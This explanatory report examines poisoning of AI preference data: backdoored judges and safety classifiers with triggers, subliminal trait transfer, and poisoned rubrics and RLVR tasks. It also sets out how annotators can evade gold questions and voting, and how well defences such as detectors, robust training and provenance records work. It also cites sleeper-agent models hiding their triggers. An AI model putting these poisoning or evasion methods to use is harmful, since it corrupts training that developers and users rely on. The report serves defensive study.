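A developer who wants a cheap or specialised judge can train one on answers that someone has already scored. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on about 100,000 examples scored from 1 to 5. They poisoned the judge to try to make it give top marks to any answer containing a trigger, such as the rare string "cf". They also trained a chatbot for the attacker that put the trigger in everything it wrote.

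They considered three levels of access to the judge's training data.

| Level of access | Example | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Publishing web pages that a developer later collects | The text, but not its score or whether the developer uses it |
| Partial | Working as an annotator | The text and its score, but not which part of the dataset to poison |
| Full | Publishing a corrupted judge for others to download, or sabotage inside a company | The text, the scores and the choice of examples |

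An attacker with minimal access can't change any scores, so the team added the trigger only to answers that already had the top score. This imitates someone who publishes excellent text with a trigger in it. This attack raised the attacker's score by 20%. With full access and 10% of the data poisoned, the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

Poisoning 1% of the dataset, about 1,000 examples, was enough for a single trigger word to triple the attacker's score. The judge then rated the attacker's model first 76.4% of the time. A thousand examples is a lot for one annotator to poison, but not for someone who uploads a dataset.

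Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for safety classifiers, which decide whether a prompt is toxic. The classifiers then passed toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time according to the abstract, or 82.9% according to the introduction. At either rate, anyone who knew the trigger could get most toxic prompts past a safety filter that relied on such a classifier.

These experiments tested judges that evaluate finished models or filter their inputs. They did not use a poisoned judge's labels to train a chatbot, so any effect on training is an inference. The trigger "cf" would probably have little effect in training because, as in many of the failed PPO attacks, the model would almost never write the text that earns the reward. A trigger that ordinary answers already contain, such as a writing style or a product name, would be more dangerous. Tong and colleagues tested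 triggers based on style and sentence structure.

A poisoned safety classifier might cause harm more directly. If a developer used it to decide which prompts to train a model to refuse, the model would learn to answer toxic prompts that contain the trigger. The attacker would still have to get some of those prompts into the training set.

The most effective remedy Tong and colleagues found was model merging, which means averaging the weights of two or more models. They merged a poisoned judge that scores single answers with a poisoned judge that compares pairs. The attack success rate on the merged judge was close to 0%, and the judge kept its accuracy on ordinary answers. It isn't obvious why averaging two poisoned judges should remove the backdoor, and merging may not work as well against every attack. Merging also requires access to the weights, which developers don't have for closed models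 such as GPT-4.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A judge might also pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the answers it compares. This possibility comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

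Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared with LoRA training, which the DPO experiments also used, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only about 13% when the system prompt was empty.

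Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't explain how the service trains models, so we don't know whether it uses LoRA. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that read images. Numerical labels from a biased model passed on part of its preference to a student that started from the same model.

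Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preference labels alone could carry a trait. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy acted as the judge and gave each sequence this score:

score = log p(sequence | judge told to love cats) − log p(sequence | neutral judge)

The score measures how much more likely the judge would be to write the sequence if it loved cats. The team used the highest-scoring sequence as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The table shows the change in each model's preference for the animal, in points, compared with a control model.

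| Animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

A judge can influence a model's preference for cats or lions by choosing between lists of numbers. The abstract's claim that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training held for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen sequences, but under DPO the difference shrank in the second round for all three animals.

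The scoring formula also makes transfer easier than it would be in practice, because subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the bias. An ordinary judge reads two answers and picks the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried this with a judge biased only by its instructions, the preference did not transfer in the intended direction. The model trained on the original labels showed a stronger preference for the animal than the model trained on swapped labels did in 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. If the labels had no effect, these figures should be near 50%. A judge biased by fine-tuning transferred the preference better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

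*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) looked for the same effect in group relative policy optimisation. The students were two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was usually another copy of the student with a favourite animal. This time the reward was the judge's full score, with no neutral score subtracted. The animal preference measurably transferred in 17 of 48 settings.

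The transfer was small. In one case Kim and Choi give, the relative likelihood of two animals' names differed by about 7% between runs with different judges. In several of the successful settings, the animal the model actually named hardly changed. But they report that undesirable traits, such as rudeness, could reach the student's answers in the same way.

They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which suggests that using a judge unrelated to the model in training is an easy precaution. Some developers do the opposite. DeepSeek, for example, had DeepSeek-V4 grade its own answers. These studies are too small and artificial to show that this caused any problem.

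A different method worked across models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, which leaves every answer and label untouched and only decides which existing pairs to keep. It gives each pair a weight:

w = [log p(chosen | prompt, s) − log p(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log p(chosen | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt)]

A preference pair gets a high weight if an instruction describing the unwanted trait makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used a model with 1 billion parameters to score 740,000 public pairs, adjusted the weights for length, and kept the top 25,000. They made one selection to transmit sycophancy and another for general malice. The effects carried over to other kinds of student models.

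This is the most realistic of the subliminal attacks, because someone could publish such a selection as a cleaned-up version of a popular dataset. A reviewer who checked the labels against the original would find that they all match. But the attacker has to choose the entire training set, and a developer who mixed the 25,000 pairs with others would dilute the effect. The same paper presents SALVE, a method that analyses such a dataset and recovers an instruction describing the hidden trait, so the selection can leave detectable evidence even when the individual pairs don't.

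### Written criteria and automatic checks

Many developers now rely less on simple comparisons. According to the 凤凰网 report on data workers, AI companies had begun to worry that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on human ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable. Programming was an exception because, unlike a financial analysis or an advertisement, code can be run to check whether it works, so a model can learn by trial and error.

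The companies have therefore paid professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Some contractors write a prompt, an ideal answer and the criteria, which can take hours. Others review the rubrics or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. In training, an AI judge can apply the same criteria to answers that no person has read.

This changes what a dishonest expert could do. A false preference label affects one pair, but a false criterion affects every answer the model writes to that prompt. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the expert uses one of them to reward mentions of a certain drug. Group relative policy optimisation would weight each answer by its advantage:

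advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight answers meet the other nine criteria but only one mentions the drug, that answer gets a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9. Its advantage is about 2.6, and theirs is about −0.4. These advantages would be the same if the drug criterion were worth only 1% of the score, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. In practice, the answers would usually differ on other criteria, which would weaken the effect. The attack fails if none of the eight answers mentions the drug.

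However, a rubric is easier to review than a label that records only which answer was better, because reviewers can read what each criterion rewards. A reviewer with medical knowledge would probably question a criterion that required a particular brand, but might miss a subtler one, such as a requirement to warn about side effects only for a competitor's drug. An AI judge usually still decides whether each answer meets the criteria, so a corrupted judge remains a problem.

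Attackers can poison the training tasks even when rewards come from an automatic check rather than a judge or human preferences. *Backdoors in RLVR* shows this for mathematics, science and programming. The attack added 200 malicious tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks, a poisoning rate of about 2%, without changing the checking program. In the mathematics test, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were harmful when the trigger was present rose from 9% to 76%. Its ability to solve ordinary problems barely declined.

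The poisoned tasks contained harmful requests, which would stand out among mathematics problems if anyone searched for them. But such training sets often come from public collections, and a developer who trusts the automatic checker may see little reason to read the tasks.

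## How well screening, statistical filters and provenance records work

Most of the laboratory attacks faced no defence. In a commercial pipeline, a false label may have to get past checks on the annotator, the dataset and the finished model. Checks on annotators catch careless and greedy ones fairly well, but an attacker who mislabels only chosen items can pass most of them. Statistical filters have done poorly in the few tests against deliberate poisoning. The most promising measure is simply to get the data for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning from different sources.

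### Identity checks and entry tests

An identity check links an account to a real person, which makes running many accounts more expensive and identifies someone the firm can dismiss or sue. People who rent accounts have found ways around these checks, and a check can't show whether someone who signs up under their own name intends to poison the data.

Qualification tests keep out spammers much better than they keep out attackers, because they measure whether applicants can do the work. An attacker needs to understand the subject to make false labels look plausible, and that understanding is enough to pass the test.

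### Why gold questions miss a selective liar

Firms mix gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work so that annotators can't tell them apart. Suppose 85 of the 1,700 pairs an annotator labels are gold questions, and a careful, honest annotator gets 95% of those right. That annotator would miss about 4, and someone who guesses would miss about 42. Someone who falsifies one label in eight at random would miss about 14, which a firm should notice.

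Suppose the annotator lies only about one drug, which appears in 1% of the pairs. If the gold questions cover the same mix of subjects, on average fewer than one of the 85 will be about the drug. The annotator can falsify all the other labels about the drug and still score about as well as an honest colleague.

A backdoor with a secret trigger is even safer for the attacker. The firm doesn't know the trigger when it writes the gold questions, so none of them will contain it. But a natural trigger, such as an angry tone, could appear in a gold question by chance.

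A firm can write extra gold questions on subjects that someone might want to manipulate, such as medicines, elections and well-known brands. This should help, but the firm has to guess which subject an attacker will target. Gold questions also need an undisputed answer, and an attacker with a subtle aim has the least reason to lie on comparisons of that kind.

### Second and third opinions

Several annotators can judge the same pair and decide it by majority vote. If a share p of the annotators is malicious and the firm assigns three at random, the attackers hold at least two of the three votes with probability

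3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With 5% malicious annotators, this comes to 0.7%, or about 308 pairs in a dataset of 42,500. That is more than the 212 that poisoned Rando and Tramèr's reward model. But random assignment would scatter the 308 across all subjects, and few of those pairs would contain a trigger.

The formula assumes that honest annotators never pick the worse answer. If they sometimes do, one attacker and one mistaken honest annotator are enough to win the vote. The table assumes that attackers always vote for the worse answer and that honest annotators make mistakes independently.

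| Honest annotators who pick the worse answer | Wrong majorities, no attackers | Wrong majorities, 5% attackers | Increase with three votes | Increase with a single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 18% | 8.6% | 12.5% | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 37% | 30.9% | 35.4% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |

Voting nearly eliminates the attackers' influence on obvious comparisons but hardly reduces it on difficult ones. It increases their influence on very close comparisons, because the two honest annotators often split and leave the attacker with the deciding vote. The 37% in the last row is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's workers disagreed with its researchers in 2022.

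Majority voting among annotators should work well against a harmful backdoor, because the attacker has to mislabel fairly obvious comparisons, such as one between a refusal and instructions for violence. When honest annotators outvote the attacker, the attacker's own prompt gets an honest label, which trains the model to ignore the trigger. A slight bias towards one of two similar products would be harder to stop by voting.

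Colluding accounts undermine the calculation because their assignments may not be random. If one person secretly controls four of the 20 annotator accounts on a specialist project, random assignment would give that person a majority on 8.8% of pairs, far more than 0.7%. If annotators can choose their tasks from a list, the same person could put two accounts on every pair that matters and win every vote. To prevent this, a firm would have to assign the tasks itself and look for accounts that agree with each other suspiciously often.

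### Reviewing a sample

Firms can also have a senior worker check a random sample of the labels, and even a small sample will usually include a false one. A 1% sample has about a 12% chance (0.99²¹²) of containing none of the 212 false labels, and a 5% sample has about a one in 50,000 chance.

The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned label as an attack, which is much harder. If reviewers disagree with 18% of honest labels, a 5% review of 42,500 pairs would cover 2,125 labels and produce about 380 disagreements over honest labels and about 9 over the attacker's. Each of those 9 would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. A reviewer who reads the prompts would probably wonder why several end in "SUDO", but might see nothing odd about several angry prompts.

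Sorting the disagreements by annotator helps a great deal when the false labels come from one person. If one annotator supplied all 212 false labels among 850, reviewing 5% of that person's work would find about 14 disagreements, compared with about 8 for an honest annotator, which is enough to justify a closer look. If 25 annotators shared the false labels, each would have only eight or nine, and the same review would usually find none of them.

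Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers would also help. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic's team did not explore this in 2022 because the results with a single annotator were good. A team concerned only with data quality has no particular reason to divide the work.

### Searching the data for anomalies

In *Best-of-Venom*, the study that planted brand names, Baumgärtner and colleagues measured the planted answers against the originals and found them very similar in meaning and wording. They inferred that anomaly detection and clustering would fail against their attack. They didn't run a detector, though the study is sometimes cited for the claim that nobody can detect poisoned preferences.

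Some of their other measurements suggest that detection might be possible. They compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of texts use each word equally often. In Anthropic's data, the divergence was 0.15 between preferred and rejected answers and 0.27 between preferred and planted answers. In the Reddit data, the figures were 0.11 and 0.32, respectively. The planted answers in Anthropic's data were also longer than the good originals 77% of the time.

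These comparisons use groups that the researchers already knew to be clean or poisoned, whereas a detector would have to find the groups first. But each attack added at least 2,000 pairs that all mentioned the same company, organisation or group of people. Anyone who compared how often names appeared in the old and new versions of the dataset would have a good chance of spotting the attack. This would be harder for someone who had only the poisoned version.

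Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs in their DPO data, then ran detectors on it based on three ideas from research on image classifiers.

The spectral method takes the numbers that a model's last layers produce for each training example, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the examples furthest along it. In image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to gather there, but they did not in Mistral 7B, where removing the top 10% of the data missed most of the poison.

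Another method groups examples by their gradients, on the theory that poisoned examples pull the model in an unusual direction. Most of the poisoned pairs ended up in the same groups as clean ones. The few groups that were mostly poisoned contained one to five pairs each, too few for their removal to matter.

The last method removes examples with high loss. A rare false label should be hard to predict and so have a high loss, but discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss also missed most of the poisoned pairs. A likely reason is that the false labels are consistent with each other. Once the model learns that the trigger reverses the preference, the poisoned pairs no longer have a high loss.

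Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried discarding the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss. This removed about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had picked those that a clean model had learned most firmly, but it did not work well when the attacker picked pairs at random or by gradient.

Even in the successful case, catching 60% of the roughly 2,130 poisoned pairs would leave around 850 in the dataset. After the filter had also removed nearly 3,000 honest pairs, poisoned pairs would make up about 2.2% of the remaining data. In the same study, 0.5% was enough to seriously damage Llama 2 when the attacker chose the pairs well. The remaining poisoned pairs may be less potent than those the filter caught, but nobody retrained a model on the filtered data to find out.

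The published version of the study concludes that its attacks can evade existing anomaly detection. This is fair for the methods it tested, but those are general-purpose and don't consider the content of the text. *SAFER* argues more broadly that most research on preference poisoning demonstrates weaknesses without systematically studying detection or correction. It describes three newer filters, COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which use rules of thumb or combine several models to handle poor-quality preference data. It warns that these filters tend to rely on overall statistics and can overlook unusual but valuable labels. *SAFER* proposes looking for individual features inside a reward model that point to problematic preference pairs.

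### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some developers might prefer to leave the false labels in and make training less sensitive to them. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama 2 7B, using their attack that lowers answer quality when a trigger appears. One of the four, rDPO, has a loss designed for noisy labels.

| Training method | Fall in helpfulness with trigger | Fall in harmlessness with trigger | Change in helpfulness without trigger |
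|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |

The method built for noisy labels was about as vulnerable as ordinary DPO, since it assumes random errors and the errors here were coordinated. IPO, which limits how strongly a model can fit any one preference, reduced the attack's effect by about a quarter on average. But its answers without the trigger differed most from those of a clean model.

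*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests its Trim-K method, which removes the pairs whose labels could do the most harm, against an attacker who flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Reddit dataset. The researchers measured how far the resulting model's preferences among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on clean labels.

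Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018 against an attacker who flipped the labels on the pairs with the greatest possible impact. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Trim-K ranks pairs by the same measure of impact that the attacker used. Flipping a label doesn't change the ranking, so Trim-K removed the pairs this attacker had chosen.

A more realistic attacker, who flipped labels to steer the model towards a particular target, was harder to stop. The fair baseline is a version of DPO that also penalises large changes to the model but removes no data. Its distance was 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced this by 9%, to 0.118. A softer version of Trim-K, which gives the high-impact pairs less weight instead of removing them, reduced the distance by 5%.

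The paper describes the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of practical rates. At 20% to 30%, the defended versions did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets. At lower rates, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. Since most laboratory backdoors need 5% or less, using this defence against them could leave a developer with a worse model. The main experiments used a simple log-linear model with 384 features, and only preliminary ones used anything more complicated.

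DPO's β setting, which keeps the model close to its starting point, offers some protection as well. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their backdoor became stronger when they lowered β. But a high β also limits what the model can learn from honest labels, so a developer can't raise it indefinitely.

### Keeping the two kinds of training data apart

Many laboratory attacks used the same poisoned pairs for both reward model training and supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using different data sources for the two stages, or at least a trusted source for the reward model.

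They tested part of this idea by having an unpoisoned reward model pick the best of each batch of answers from their poisoned language models. It rarely picked answers with the planted name after fine-tuning or the first round of best-of-N training, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model scored them highly. It picked them often only once most of the answers contained the name.

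This was a simulation of the defence, because the answers in the later rounds came from models that the poisoned reward model had already shaped, and nobody trained a language model on the clean reward model's choices. With a clean reward model from the start, the name would probably never have become so common.

The PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues are better evidence, because poisoning only one of the two datasets left almost no backdoor in the final model. An attacker who can reach only one dataset would therefore find at least this kind of backdoor much harder to plant.

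Keeping fine-tuning and preference data separate won't stop every attack. RankPoison made answers longer even when the fine-tuning data was clean, and DPO has no separate reward model to protect. Separation also fails if both datasets come from the same labelling firm, or from the same public collection under different names. A smaller reward model is a poor substitute. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried one in the hope that it would ignore a small amount of poison, but it still strongly favoured most of the planted answers, except for criticism on Anthropic's data.

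Developers can also avoid preference labels altogether when a program can check the answers. This does not always prevent poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues mention that earlier researchers poisoned this kind of training in a decentralised system, where untrusted computers wrote some of the answers.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A developer who has missed the poison in the data can still look for its effects in the trained model. The largest such effort was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models from elsewhere and never see the training data. It did little work on finding poison in datasets.

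Teams submitted programs to tell clean models from poisoned ones, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is quick but becomes less reliable as models get larger. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It was arguably the more successful, but it needs much more computing power.

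The scores are ROC-AUC values, which measure the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a round with large language models, the top four detectors all scored 1, but every backdoor in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst scored close to 0.5.

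This second test was small, with only 12 poisoned models. Results were better in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, where most detectors lost less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker. The drop in the second test is still a concern for preference poisoning, because the backdoors it plants are often unreliable, as they were in *GREAT*.

The TrojAI language-model backdoors were also simpler because each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. A model poisoned through preference data may instead become more willing to answer harmful requests in general, with different wording each time. Trigger inversion would then have no particular response to work back from, which would probably make the trigger harder to find.

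Evaluators had more success recognising an active backdoor from a language model's internal activity. Simple classifiers scored 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come later. However, the evaluators trained these classifiers on examples containing the trigger, so someone would have to find the trigger before the method could confirm a suspicion or monitor a known backdoor.

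Clean models sometimes have "natural trojans", weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in the training data, and detectors can mistake these for planted ones. A developer who finds strange behaviour may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted it.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, according to Reese and colleagues. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its complete removal. Merging models worked well on poisoned AI judges, but only in a narrow test. Reese and colleagues also cite research on "sleeper agents", in which ordinary safety training failed to remove planted behaviour. Training the models on examples meant to provoke that behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better, which hid the problem.

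Behavioural tests before release have a similar weakness, since testers are unlikely to use the trigger. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with dates, adding "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, but between 27 and 32 for 2024 to 2027, although 2026 and 2027 had never appeared in training. A tester who used only the earlier dates would have seen normal behaviour. However, the attack also required adding dates to all the clean prompts, which an ordinary annotator couldn't do.

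TrojAI's researchers also ran detectors on models from public repositories and have found no coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the best-known chatbots, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The programme had limited opportunity to study RLHF, and its report lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas it covered only partly or not at all.

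### What a provenance record can prove

A provenance record shows who made each item of data, when, and how it later changed. The term covers several kinds of document that prove quite different things.

The weakest provenance record is a dataset card, the description that accompanies a dataset on a site such as Hugging Face. It might list the source of the prompts, the instructions to annotators and the known faults. This information helps users, but the publisher writes the card, so a dishonest publisher can falsify any of it.

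A signed version gives better evidence. The publisher runs the file through a function that produces a short code called a hash, which changes if even one label changes. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

File hashes and signatures protect against someone who alters the data on its way to the developer. Reese and colleagues describe one such risk for web datasets, whose files are sometimes spread across many internet domains. An attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the files there. Comparing the new files with the original hashes would expose the change. The same check would catch an intruder who altered a labelling firm's files after the firm had signed them, unless the intruder had also stolen the signing key.

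A signature can't detect problems that were in the data before it was signed. The faulty scores in UltraFeedback would have passed the check because they were in the original file. A poisoned copy that an attacker publishes and signs under a new name would also pass, because a signature identifies the supplier but doesn't establish that they were honest.

Records of individual labels are the most useful against a dishonest annotator. For each label, the firm can log the account, the time, the exact prompt and answers, the project's instructions and any later edits. It can then check what share of the labels on a subject came from one person, and whether groups of accounts agree too often. If it catches someone lying, it can remove all of that person's labels and tell customers which deliveries contained them. Without the log, it might have to throw away the whole dataset or hope the damage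 was small.

Such a log is only as reliable as the identities in it. It would attribute work done on a rented account to the account's owner, and 40 accounts run by one person would look like 40 people. When a developer merges datasets or converts scores into preference pairs, the software also has to keep each label's record, or the developer can no longer trace the label to its source.

An insider might be able to edit both the labels and the log. Reese and colleagues recount a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of an AI model by tampering with code. Tampering with labels would be easier to trace if nobody could overwrite the log and another team held a copy. The log would not capture a training program swapping the labels after reading them, so the company would also need records of its code to detect that.

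### What official rules ask for and what developers disclose

In May 2025, US security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, and signing both the original data and later revisions. It explicitly covers RLHF datasets, which include preference labels. The guidance is voluntary, and signatures would not prevent or detect a false label from an authorised annotator.

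The US standards agency NIST updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in the same year. The taxonomy includes poisoning during RLHF as a form of attack and describes possible defences. It gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary, but it sets no standards for labelling firms, such as a minimum number of second labels.

The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to complete a training-data summary, but they don't have to describe how they check preference labels. The summary covers the main sources of data, and its questions about processing concern copyright and the removal of illegal content. It has no heading for preference labels, and a company could complete every required section without mentioning gold questions, second opinions or provenance records.

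Most publicly known checks apply to people and accounts, such as Outlier's identity verification, Mercor's background checks and Arena's filter for abnormal voters. Even Anthropic's unusually open 2022 paper describes few checks on the labels themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may check their preference labels thoroughly in private, and they have good reason to withhold details that would help someone evade the checks. But they could disclose, at little risk, the share of pairs that receive a second label, the largest share of labels from any one account, and whether the reward model and the fine-tuning data have separate sources.
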